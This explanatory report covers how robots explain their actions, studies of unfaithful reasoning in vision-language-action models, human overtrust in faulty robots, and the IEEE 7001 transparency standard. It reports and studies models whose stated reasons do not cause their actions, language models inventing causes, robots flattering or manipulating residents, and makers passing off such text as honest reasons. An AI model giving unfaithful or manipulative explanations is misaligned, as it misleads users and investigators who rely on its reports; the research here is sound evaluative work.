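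## Can a robot say truthfully why it acted, and does that help people?

A recorder can preserve what a robot sensed and did, but few of the people affected will read the log. Most want a short explanation in words, usually on the spot. A faithful explanation gives the cause of the action, while a merely plausible one gives a reason that makes sense but may not have influenced it. Listeners often can't tell the two apart, so it matters how the robot produces its explanations.

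Suppose a delivery robot carrying linen along a hospital corridor stops, although nothing is in its way. Its vision software has mistaken the glare of sunlight on a freshly mopped floor for an obstacle. A nurse stuck behind the robot asks why it stopped. There are four main ways to produce an answer, and each can go wrong.

### Reading the trace of a program with goals

Some robots choose their actions with a belief-desire-intention program. Its beliefs are statements about the robot and its surroundings, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers write plans in advance, along with the conditions under which the program may select each one.

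Vincent Koeman, Louise Dennis and colleagues used a program of this kind to build a prototype in *The "Why Did You Do That?" Button* (2019). The program saves a trace, a list of events such as a new belief or the choice of a plan. When a user asks about an action, the software works back through the trace to the events that led to it. It leaves out steps that would mean little to the user and translates the rest into ordinary English with a dictionary written for that robot.

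In the corridor, the answer would be something like "I stopped because I believed there was an obstacle ahead, and I must not hit obstacles." This accurately describes the program's decision. The nurse can see that the floor is clear, so she can tell that the belief is wrong. But she doesn't learn why the robot formed it, because the trace starts with the belief, and the neural network that interpreted the image produced no list of reasons.

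A photograph of a shining floor would help the nurse much more than the word "obstacle". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. All its sensor data passes through the component that makes the decisions, so the data behind each belief is available later. If an operator asks why the rover changed its route, it can cite an obstacle and show the image so the operator can check.

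The design can also answer questions about things the rover hasn't done. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a point very close to a drum. The software would test the instruction without moving the rover, find the condition that blocks it, and report that the point is nearer to the drum than the rules allow. This could be more useful than explaining past actions, which people in the household survey by Wachowiak and colleagues considered less important. However, the rover was a worked example, and Luckcuck and colleagues had yet to implement the architecture.

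A trace is also incomplete if something outside the program moves or stops the robot. Many robots have a separate safety circuit that can cut power to the wheels. If that circuit had stopped the linen robot, the trace might contain no decision to stop.

### Counterfactuals from a causal model

Another method is to give the robot a model of what causes what and use it to work out what would have happened otherwise. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review such methods using the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. Each rung answers a harder question than the one below:

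| Rung | Expression | Question about the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(stop \| glare) | How often does the robot stop when there is glare? |
| Doing | P(stop \| do(blind down)) | How likely is it to stop if someone lowers the blind? |
| Imagining | P(stop<sub>blind down</sub> \| blind up, stopped) | It stopped with the blind up. Would it have stopped with the blind down? |

The nurse's question belongs on the top rung because she is asking about one particular stop. A very simple model is enough to answer it:

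obstacle reading = glare or box

stop = obstacle reading or person close by or low battery

That afternoon there was glare but no box, nobody close by and plenty of charge, so the model predicts a stop. Without the glare, and with everything else the same, it predicts that the robot keeps going. The robot can therefore answer, "I stopped because of the glare. If the blind had been down, I would have carried on," and the nurse knows to lower the blind.

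A robot's counterfactual explanation depends on the accuracy of its causal model, but it sounds equally precise when the model is wrong. If the designers never thought of glare, the model contains no cause for the obstacle reading, and the robot can only report that it detected something. As in accident investigation, simply checking whether the robot would have acted the same way without the glare would also wrongly rule out the glare as a cause if someone had been standing close to the robot at the same time.

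### A language model that reads the logs

A large language model can generate fluent English answers to almost any question about a log, without a hand-written dictionary or causal model. Suppose the linen robot's log contains "obstacle detected at 0.9 m, path blocked, waiting". The model's output for the nurse might be that someone was standing in the way and the robot was letting them pass.

The log doesn't record a person, but obstacles in hospital corridors often are people, so a language model is likely to fill the gap this way. The nurse was behind the robot, so may well believe it. With a long log, the model can instead pick out an irrelevant battery warning and present it as the cause. The model also can't recover a cause that the robot never logged, such as the glare.

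### HEXAR

These methods have different weaknesses, so a robot might use several. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) describe an add-on that gives each part of a robot its own explainer and adds a selector to choose which explainer should answer. They built it for TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which performed household tasks in a studio apartment.

The TIAGo robot had five explainers. One language model explained the task plan, and another used the logs to explain navigation. A causal model produced counterfactuals about asking people for help. A fixed template explained speech timeouts. For pizza recommendations, LIME, a standard technique, ranked the ingredients by their influence on the choice.

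The selector first checks whether the last plan was invalid or one of its steps failed. If so, it calls the explainer for that part of the robot. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

The team compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers. They staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle on the route, a robot still plugged into its charger, or a person who refused to help. They ran each situation with three versions of the task and asked three questions about each run, ranging from "What happened?" to more specific ones. This gave 180 explanations for each method.

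| Method | Named the root cause | Included something false | Named the cause and nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 seconds |
| All five explainers merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 seconds |
| One language model reading everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 seconds |

The merged version usually gave the true cause but often added a false one. When the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was charging, the explanation correctly mentioned the charger but also cited a nonexistent mistake in the plan. Giving a language model more material therefore doesn't necessarily make its answer more accurate.

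HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the exception, someone asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. The plan had left out that step, but HEXAR chose the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough information. That answer is much better for a user than an invented reason.

The results are good, but the test suited the design because each situation had one main cause and the selector chose one explainer. In the case of Rose, whose care robot failed to call for help, several things had gone wrong at once, and a single explainer would probably have missed some of them. The same team designed the explainers, staged the situations and judged the answers, although the three judges did not know which method had produced each answer and rarely disagreed. The study measured whether the explanations were accurate, but it could not show whether they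 helped anyone because no users took part.

HEXAR would also have trouble with the glare. Its navigation explainer relies on the robot's logs, and in the corridor those logs record an obstacle that isn't there. The team's situations included real obstacles and a robot that was wrong about its own position, but no falsely detected obstacles.

### Text and features from the model that moved the robot

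HEXAR depends on a robot built from separate parts, but a vision-language-action model may leave no plan or navigation log to explain. Some of these models write a short text before they act, such as "Stop, because a box is blocking the corridor." The text may not be the real reason for the stop, even though the same network produced both.

However, the network might have chosen to stop directly from the image, without relying on the text it wrote. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action. Writing a text could improve a robot's performance even if the text describes its decisions poorly.

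A model can also show its plan without words. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a robot model that estimates depth, plots its planned path through the scene, and then generates motor commands. In the corridor, the path would end just before the glare. The nurse could see what the robot was about to do and easily compare the path with the movement that followed, but she would not learn from it why the path ended there.

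Engineers can also examine the activity inside the network. Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). When they strengthened these patterns, the movements of simulated robots and a real robot arm changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the patterns influence movement. An engineer could use the same method to test whether suppressing a pattern linked to obstacles makes the linen robot drive on. But a person has to decide what each pattern means and may get it wrong, and the nurse would still need someone to explain the result.

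### How to test whether a stated reason mattered

The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the movement changes. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a driving model that has written "lane keeping". If a researcher overwrites this with "turn right", a perfectly faithful model has to turn right, and nothing in the image may bring back the original decision. For the last step before the action, their condition amounts to this:

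p(action | do(text = t′), image) = p(action | t′)

In other words, once the text is fixed, the image has no further influence.

This requirement is too strict for a useful robot. The words "turn right" don't describe how sharply the road bends, so a car that stopped using the image after producing them would be dangerous. A more sensible requirement is that changing the stated decision changes the movement in the matching direction, and that the object mentioned in the text affected the robot's movement.

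In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edit the text that a driving model has written for a scene and measure how far the planned path moves. The edits include reversing the decision, inserting a decision from a different scene, replacing the words with meaningless dots, and deleting them.

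Any change of wording can disturb a neural network, even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also paraphrases the text and subtracts the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

To judge the size of the result, they compare it with what happens when they blank out the cameras. In a separate test, they digitally remove an object mentioned in the text, such as a stopped lorry, and run the model again.

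*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a simpler test for robot arms. It forces the model to act after only part of its reasoning and measures how much the action differs from the original. A large difference suggests that the missing reasoning mattered. But the model may also be reacting to the unusually short text, so the comparison with meaningless dots is valuable.

A researcher can also check whether the text and the movement agree. This is easier because it requires no intervention, but it can't show whether the text caused the movement. If the linen robot wrote "stopping for an obstacle" every time it stopped, the text and the movement would always agree, even if the text had no influence.

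### What the tests found in cars and robot arms

Three teams ran such tests in 2026. Manalu and colleagues examined four driving models, and *VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, examined three. *When Reasoning Helps Action*, by Karnik, Lee and colleagues, compared Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, with DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm. The table gives the main results for each model.

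| Model | Tested by | Did the text match the movement? | Did changing the text change the movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (car) | Manalu and colleagues | Stated direction matched in 187 of 202 cases | Mostly when the text was missing or meaningless |
| ORION (car) | Nguyen and colleagues | Best match of the three models | No, the text had no causal role |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (car) | Manalu and colleagues | Stated direction matched in 71 of 155 cases | Yes, by 14% to 19% of the effect of blank cameras |
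| DeepThinkVLA (arm) | Karnik and colleagues | Gripper followed 9.0% of stated intentions to grasp or release | Yes, but not in the stated direction |

In the models whose text best matches their driving, the meaning of the text affects the driving least. AutoVLA's driving nearly always matches its written decision, but reversing that decision changes the driving much less than deleting the text does. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, but its stated direction predicts where it goes no better than chance. Judging these models by how well their explanations match their actions would therefore lead people to trust the wrong ones.

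The low score for Alpamayo-1.5 may partly reflect the test. Manalu and colleagues checked whether the planned path ended to the left or right, but many of the model's texts describe a small nudge around something, which a bend in the road could easily hide. The 19% figure may also understate the importance of changing the text, because blanking the cameras is drastic. Reversing the stated decision moved the end of the path about two metres further than a paraphrase did, which on a road could mean a different lane.

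Karnik and colleagues provide better evidence that the text affects how Alpamayo-1.5 drives. They trained a separate program to predict when the model was about to write something false or inappropriate and to steer it towards better wording. With no other changes, the share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 drives, the reduction was small and could have been due to chance.

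The same correction didn't help the robot arm complete more tasks. The share of correct statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task completion rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, the arm succeeded 89 times with correct text, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no text. The gripper didn't move after about three-quarters of the arm's stated intentions to grasp or release. In some of these cases, the arm may still have been on its way to the object. But the gripper also moved the wrong way more often than the right way, which this delay can't explain.

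*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the results for Alpamayo-1.5. Its team replaced the model's text with reasons for conflicting actions, and the model's path stayed the same. But they tried this on only one scene. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's influence depends on how strongly something stands out in the image, so the result is weak evidence about other scenes and the larger tests are more convincing.

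The main part of CausalDriveBench tests 13 models on 7,285 questions about what matters in a traffic scene. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no better at predicting the car's path. This is a good reason not to infer safe driving from sensible answers, but it doesn't show whether a particular text from a model caused a particular movement of the car.

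When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the image, the new text no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because it means the models weren't just repeating stock phrases. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In the corridor, a robot might stop mentioning a box after someone removed it but still not move.

#### Making the movement match the words

If a robot's words and movements disagree, engineers can change either one. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change the movement. The simulated robot arm in the study would write a correct plan to pick up the soup, but then reach for the cream cheese. To prevent this, the method generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each in a simulator, and uses another AI model to choose the one that best matches the plan. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, the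 method improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods.

It also makes the explanation more faithful, because the plan now helps determine what the arm does. But a hospital has no perfect simulator. If the simulator doesn't include glare on a wet floor, the robot could choose a movement that matches its plan only in the simulation.

Foutter and colleagues instead reward a driving model during training when its description of the scene, its reason, its decision and its path agree. All four agreed in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to predict the path, though its planned paths were slightly less accurate. The team also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their model responded properly in both words and movement in 7.6% of cases (about five images), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. Both results are very poor, and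 the numbers are too small to show that either model is better.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still choose its path in some other way. An investigator should therefore rerun any of these models with altered text and images before accepting its text as the cause of the path it chose.

### Do explanations help people?

An accurate explanation is useful only if it helps someone understand the robot, decide how far to trust it, or step in when necessary. An explanation can improve one of these while making another worse.

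Explanations can help people fix a robot's mistakes. Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova tested this in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021). People without robotics training saw a household robot fail to pick up or move an object, then tried to identify the problem and its solution. They did best when the explanation included the circumstances of the failure and what the robot had already done. By this standard, "I can't reach the ward because something is blocking the corridor, and I have already tried to go round it" would be better than "navigation failed".

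How much a robot's explanation helps people depends on the problem. Parag Khanna and colleagues (2023) had 55 people work with a robot to fill a shelf. The robot sometimes failed and needed their help. Whether people resolved a failure depended on both the type of failure and how much the robot explained. An explanation may add little if a person can already see what is wrong.

The wording of a car's explanations can affect how safely people drive. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. People who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked it less. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the safest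 version.

#### Trust that fits the robot

More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. Omeiza and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for adjusting trust to match what a machine can do. People may not use a helpful machine if they trust it too little, or may rely on it beyond its limits if they trust it too much.

Mark Edmonds and colleagues compared kinds of explanation in *A Tale of Two Explanations* (2019), an experiment in which 150 people watched a robot open medicine bottles with safety caps. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions increased trust more than a written summary did. The explanations that built the most trust were not necessarily based on the parts of the system that contributed most to the robot's success. Designers who want to increase trust therefore have some reason to show people explanations based on parts that contributed less.

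In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Robert Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which a self-driving car explained its actions. The driving was the same whether or not the explanations contained errors, but people who heard errors were less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving as worse. This reaction is reasonable if the system that drives the car also produces the explanations, but unfair if the errors come from a separate language model that misread the car's log.

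These passengers could notice the errors because they could see the road. The nurse behind the linen robot can't see what is in front of it, so a false but plausible explanation might not reduce her trust.

Honest explanations can also make people anxious. Daniel Omeiza and colleagues put 39 people in a driving simulator for *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024). Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car perceived its surroundings accurately, but more anxious when the explanations revealed its mistakes. That anxiety may be appropriate, but a passenger who can't take over gains little from it, which is a reason to give her a way to stop the car as well as an explanation.

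Explaining why a machine makes mistakes can lead people to trust it more than they should. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated aid. The students distrusted the aid after seeing it make mistakes. Once they knew why it might make mistakes, they relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. The aid was a computer program, but a hospital robot's explanation that it sometimes mistakes glare for an obstacle could have the same effect, because people may assume that a fault with a known cause is under control.

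#### People who follow a faulty robot

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports the classic experiment on over-trust, in which the robot did not explain its choices. The robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, and all 26 people followed it, although they could have left through the door they had used to enter the building.

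In small follow-up tests, people still followed the robot after an experimenter told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most still didn't leave the way they had come in. The robot carried a sign calling it an emergency guide, and participants might reasonably have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. People might behave differently in a real emergency. Even so, the result makes it hard to rely on users to reject a bad instruction just because they have seen the robot fail.

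Colin Holbrook and colleagues found something similar in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Several hundred people had to decide quickly whether images showed enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their decisions became much less accurate. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

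Most of these experiments lasted one session, in a laboratory or online, so they can't show whether a nurse who works with the same robot for a year learns when to doubt it. They do suggest that designers should measure whether people reject wrong explanations and bad instructions, because asking people how much they trust the robot can make a misleading explanation look like a success.

### Fitting the explanation to the person

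Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* that no single form of explanation can serve everyone. A child may need short sentences and pictures, but pictures don't help someone who can't see them, and a detailed account may be too much for a person who is upset. Doğan and colleagues recommend designing explanations with the people who will hear them, and training robots on smaller, carefully chosen datasets that include groups who are often left out.

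Care homes show why this matters. A simpler sentence might have helped Rose, who didn't understand her robot's warnings about its connection.

To adapt to a user, a robot has to guess what the user is thinking or feeling, and it can guess wrong. Doğan and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps its distance and says, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." An autistic resident may avoid eye contact without being uncomfortable, in which case the robot has misunderstood him and presented its mistake as consideration. They also warn that a robot can influence a user's decisions by flattering her and adjusting to her emotions.

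Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. They gave 30 people food recommendations from a computer, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The study was small and involved no robot, but a lonely resident who talks to the same friendly machine every day may be even easier to reassure.

Some persuasion may be justified in care. If a resident keeps forgetting to drink, a robot that mentions her favourite tea may do her more good than one that recites the medical facts. Human carers often do this too, but unlike robots, they can answer for a trick that goes wrong, and residents can get to know them. A robot could also try many reasons and keep the one that works, even if it isn't true. Someone with a poor memory may be unable to notice that the reason changes from day to day.

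A workable rule is for a robot to adapt the form of its explanation to the listener but always give the same cause. If the linen robot stopped in a care home, it could tell a resident, "I'm not sure the floor is clear, so I'm waiting. You can walk past me." It could tell a staff member that it had detected an obstacle 0.9 metres ahead and show her the picture. An engineer could get the full log. The robot should not tell any of them that it stopped because it was worried about the resident. If it saves every version it gives, staff or relatives can compare them and notice when it gives people different reasons.

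The robot should also keep its explanations separate from its requests. "I've stopped because I can't see the floor clearly" explains an action, while "I've stopped because I care about you, so please take your tablets" uses an explanation to get the resident to do something. If a robot needs to encourage a resident, her care team should decide in advance what the robot may encourage her to do and which reasons it may give.

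Evidence from care robots that use large language models is still limited. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews studies of how people experience them. At one day-care unit for older people, a robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 as its makers improved it and added a language model, and it misunderstood people less often. In other studies, robots interrupted people, gave incoherent replies or repeated outdated information. Most of the evidence concerns engagement and ease of use, and little of it covers whether residents' health or care improves.

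According to Qiu and colleagues, most of these robots use the language model for talking, while their older control software is largely unchanged. Such a robot could give a fluent explanation for its stop in the corridor without having any access to the reason. Better conversation therefore doesn't settle whether a resident understands what the robot is doing, and it may encourage her to trust parts of the robot that the language model doesn't control.

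Some residents may want control more than explanation. In one study in the review, older people drew pictures with a robot and preferred to approve or reject its suggestions themselves. Another study, in dementia care, compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot. People talked readily to all three, but the robot was harder to use because they had to remember its name to get it to respond. For someone who can't remember the name, a large stop button could be more useful than even the best explanation of why the robot acted.

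## How much transparency is enough, and how is it tested?

A manufacturer that promises "transparency" could mean anything from one plain sentence for a user to a full log for an investigator. IEEE 7001-2021, the final version of the IEEE's draft transparency standard, defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. It has been in force as a voluntary standard since March 2022 (IEEE, 2022) and is free to download. Alan Winfield chaired the working group, so his papers on the standard are well informed but not independent.

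The standard applies to robots, chatbots and credit-scoring programs, and IEEE counts psychological, economic and environmental harm as well as physical injury. The standard specifies what an assessor should be able to find, but not how designers should make a robot transparent.

### Levels for users and investigators

Transparency has a separate scale, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of the five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Every level above 0 describes a property, such as a button that makes the robot explain its last action. The assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has it, so the answer is always yes or no.

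In their 2021 paper on the draft, Winfield and colleagues explain that level 1 was meant to match what well-designed robots already had or could easily add. The working group deliberately made the higher levels harder, and some depended on unfinished research.

*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) gives later wording for the user levels, taken from an August 2021 draft of the standard. They found no differences between the draft and the published standard that were significant for their study. The 2021 paper gives a shortened version for robots only, which explains some of the differences below.

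| User level | Draft in the 2021 paper | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the most recent activity |
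| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The working group therefore filled the gap at level 5, the top level. But that level now rewards adaptation, which can also help a robot flatter or mislead the person it is talking to. Level 4 became vaguer, at least in this short form, because "a given situation" could be one that has already happened, while the draft clearly required answers about the future, such as what a care robot would do if its owner fell.

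The draft levels for accident investigators are more technical:

| Investigator level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that can record and play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also contains high-level decisions |
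| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For the linen robot that stopped because of glare, a level 2 log would contain the camera image and the command that stopped the wheels. Level 3 would add the decision to stop, and level 4 would add the reason, "obstacle detected", but not the fact that glare caused the false detection.

Investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3, but user levels are not, so a robot could reach user level 3 with a "why" button but no manual. Investigator level 3 depends on a recorder standard, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that none existed for robots in general. The 2022 draft recorder standard makes the decision field optional, so a recorder could follow the draft and still not meet investigator level 3.

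### A teddy bear and a hospital cleaner

Companies can use IEEE 7001 to assess an existing robot or specify a new one. The 2021 paper gives a fictional example of each.

The existing robot is RoboTED, a teddy bear with a chatbot that runs over the internet. Its eyes are cameras that recognise faces, and motorised limbs let it shuffle and crawl. In *RoboTed* (2020), Winfield and Winkle had already looked for ways it could do harm. Someone might trip over it, or its batteries might overheat. A child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares about her, and she or her parents might trust it too much. Hackers might gain access to it, and recordings of the child might leak. The original bear also had no data log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added one.

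The new robot is a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its maker, "nextVac", already sells domestic models. The company visits healthcare sites, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and then writes down what transparency the robot will need.

| Group | What the teddy bear has | What the cleaning robot must have |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2: a manual that explains the risks to parents, and an interactive guide | Levels 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive guide |
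| Public and bystanders | Level 1: it announces that it is a robot | Levels 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, physical cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
| Certifiers | Level 2: a toy safety certificate and a description of how the maker validated the bear | Level 3: the same kind of evidence, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | Level 2: a log of inputs and outputs | Level 3: a standard log that includes high-level decisions |
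| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 2: an ethical risk assessment | Level 4: quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete records of all three |

The cleaning robot needs more transparency because it works among patients and visitors, in a sector with extra safety rules. A stranger in a corridor can't read the manual, so lights and visible sensors matter more than they do for a toy in a bedroom. But the high level of transparency for lawyers is partly due to what nextVac already has, including its quality certificate and governance procedures. A start-up with an identical robot might choose a lower level, although an injured patient's lawyer would need the same evidence.

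nextVac also gives reasons for declining some levels. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot will have few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It doesn't log reasons or supply visualisation tools because the robot's behaviour is simple and it won't learn.

This is sensible if the robot follows a short list of fixed rules, since an engineer could work out the reason for a decision from the sensor readings. It is less convincing if the robot uses a neural network trained in advance to recognise obstacles. Such a robot could have only three behaviours and still drive into a patient's foot. A level 4 log might show that the robot had recorded the path as clear, in which case investigators would look at its vision rather than its route planning. A nurse whose way is blocked by the robot would also learn from a flashing light that it is waiting, but not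 what it is waiting for.

nextVac's choice of safety standard is odd too. The specification mentions ISO 10218, which is for industrial robots. In their paper on accident investigation, Winfield and colleagues describe ISO 13482, which covers mobile servant robots and lists people's lack of awareness of a robot among its hazards. That seems closer to a hospital corridor.

The two columns also show different things. The bear's column records the transparency levels it has, so it doesn't show that level 2 is enough for a toy. Several of the harms that Winfield and Winkle feared could come from what the bear says. An investigator might therefore want to know why its chatbot encouraged a child to keep a secret, but the bear's log doesn't contain decisions or reasons. On this point, the toy arguably needs a higher level than the vacuum cleaner.

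### How a risk assessment sets the level

IEEE 7001 doesn't set a level of transparency for each kind of robot. Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose one. This is a review, done at design time, of the physical, psychological and social harms a robot could cause. They describe it as the counterpart of accident investigation, because it looks for the same kinds of failure before anyone is hurt.

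The method comes from BS 8611, a British standard that Winfield and colleagues think is almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The standard is guidance rather than a code of practice. Its 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each risk, it suggests ways to reduce the harm and to check that those measures work.

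BSI replaced that edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), in March 2023. According to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the revision updated the main table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks better. In the 2016 edition, those clauses covered ethical measures and how to verify them. The new edition still treats ethical hazards as broader than physical ones. The 2021 paper relies on the 2016 edition, so a company following the paper's examples should repeat the assessment with the newer text.

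The teddy bear example shows how a hazard determines the level of transparency needed. Parents may trust the bear too much, so they need a manual that explains this risk, which is level 1 for users. Without a recorder, nobody could reconstruct an accident. The designers recommend adding one, which would raise the bear from level 0 to level 2 for investigators.

nextVac works in a loop. It drafts the transparency requirements, turns them into a product specification and then assesses the ethical risks of that product. If the assessment reveals a new hazard, the company revises the design and the transparency levels, and repeats the process until the product is feasible and deals with the risks.

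However, the 2021 paper doesn't say how to convert a hazard's severity into a level. Two companies could agree that a robot might break someone's hip and still disagree about whether to log its reasons. Each company makes this choice itself and would have to pay for the better recorder. Outside checks are also limited, because level 2 for lawyers requires a risk assessment to exist but doesn't require it to be good.

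A regulator could solve much of this problem by setting minimum transparency levels for particular robots. For example, it might require level 4 for investigators in any robot that moves among pedestrians. The working group hoped that others would write more specific versions of the standard for vehicles or healthcare, but IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects for the group.

Researchers have applied BS 8611 to a real robot as well as to invented ones. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the standard's risk assessment with an "ethics canvas" to examine how such a robot might do harm directly or indirectly. Winfield co-wrote the paper, so it shows that the method is usable but not that hospitals or manufacturers have adopted it independently.

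### What "compliant" can hide

A robot needs to reach level 1 for only one group to comply with the draft. A delivery robot with a good user manual, no recorder and no identification for bystanders would comply. The manual is for customers and staff, so the robot's compliance would not help someone it knocked over.

Winfield and colleagues recognise this and call a bare claim of compliance misleading. They want companies to publish the result for each group. A hospital could then see that a robot scores 2 for users and 0 for investigators, and refuse to buy it. Averaging the scores would also hide the problem, and the levels aren't units that can sensibly be added.

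A yes-or-no test can also miss poor quality. An assessor can easily confirm that a robot has a "why" button, but it is much harder to check that the answer is honest ("truthful" in the later wording), as the definition of transparency requires. A maker could log the text that a vision-language-action model writes before it moves and present it as the reason that level 4 requires, even if the text had no influence on the movement. Assessors would need to rerun the model with altered text before awarding the level, a test the 2021 paper doesn't describe.

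Winfield and colleagues describe several other limits. The working group disagreed about whether a raw log is enough or whether people need an explanation, which is the machine's own interpretation and may add errors. It was also unclear whether a neural network is transparent if experts can inspect every part but can't understand what the parts do together. The group sometimes couldn't predict why people would want the information, which made it hard to decide how much to require. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that explanations can also make people over-confident. Some of the higher levels of transparency needed techniques that weren't yet usable, such as better ways to verify systems that learn.

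Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing robots that learn is especially useful if it exposes gaps. They are right, provided the maker has to publish them. An insurer, or a city deciding whether to allow a robot on its pavements, would benefit from knowing that the robot scored zero for transparency to investigators.

### Designers' doubts

The people who would have to apply the standard were less confident that its levels could be tested. Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who designed, built or managed automated systems, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of the first three user levels in a scenario from the standard, either video moderation or credit scoring.

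Only four thought the level was appropriate, while half thought it would be under certain conditions and seven rejected it. One engineer tried to judge whether a system provided "accessible information" but didn't know who the users were, what they needed or whether any were disabled, and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question." This is a serious objection to a standard that is supposed to have a simple test for each level, because two assessors could examine the same manual and disagree about whether it passes.

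The survey also raised doubts about the order of the levels, which are supposed to become progressively harder to provide. Half of the 32 people who rated interactive training material (level 2) expected it to be difficult to provide, but only 11 of 31 said so about explaining the most recent activity (level 3). Level 5 was considered difficult by 26 of 32. Only 10 of the 40 said they were likely to provide level 2, 3 or 5. The most common obstacle was lack of time.

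The sample was small, mostly European and drawn largely from technology companies, and neither scenario involved a robot. One interviewee pointed out that an explanation may frustrate a refused loan applicant if it doesn't help her change the outcome. After a robot accident, though, an explanation can help prevent another. But the complaint about vague wording applies just as much to robots, and examples of manuals and explanations that pass and fail would make the standard easier to use.

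### Privacy and security

Transparency for one person can reduce another's privacy. If a visiting friend asks the teddy bear why it mentioned a nightmare, a truthful answer might reveal what its owner told it. Winfield and colleagues mention this danger and note that secrecy is often the first line of defence against attackers. For example, a detailed public description of a delivery robot's sensors could help a thief disable them.

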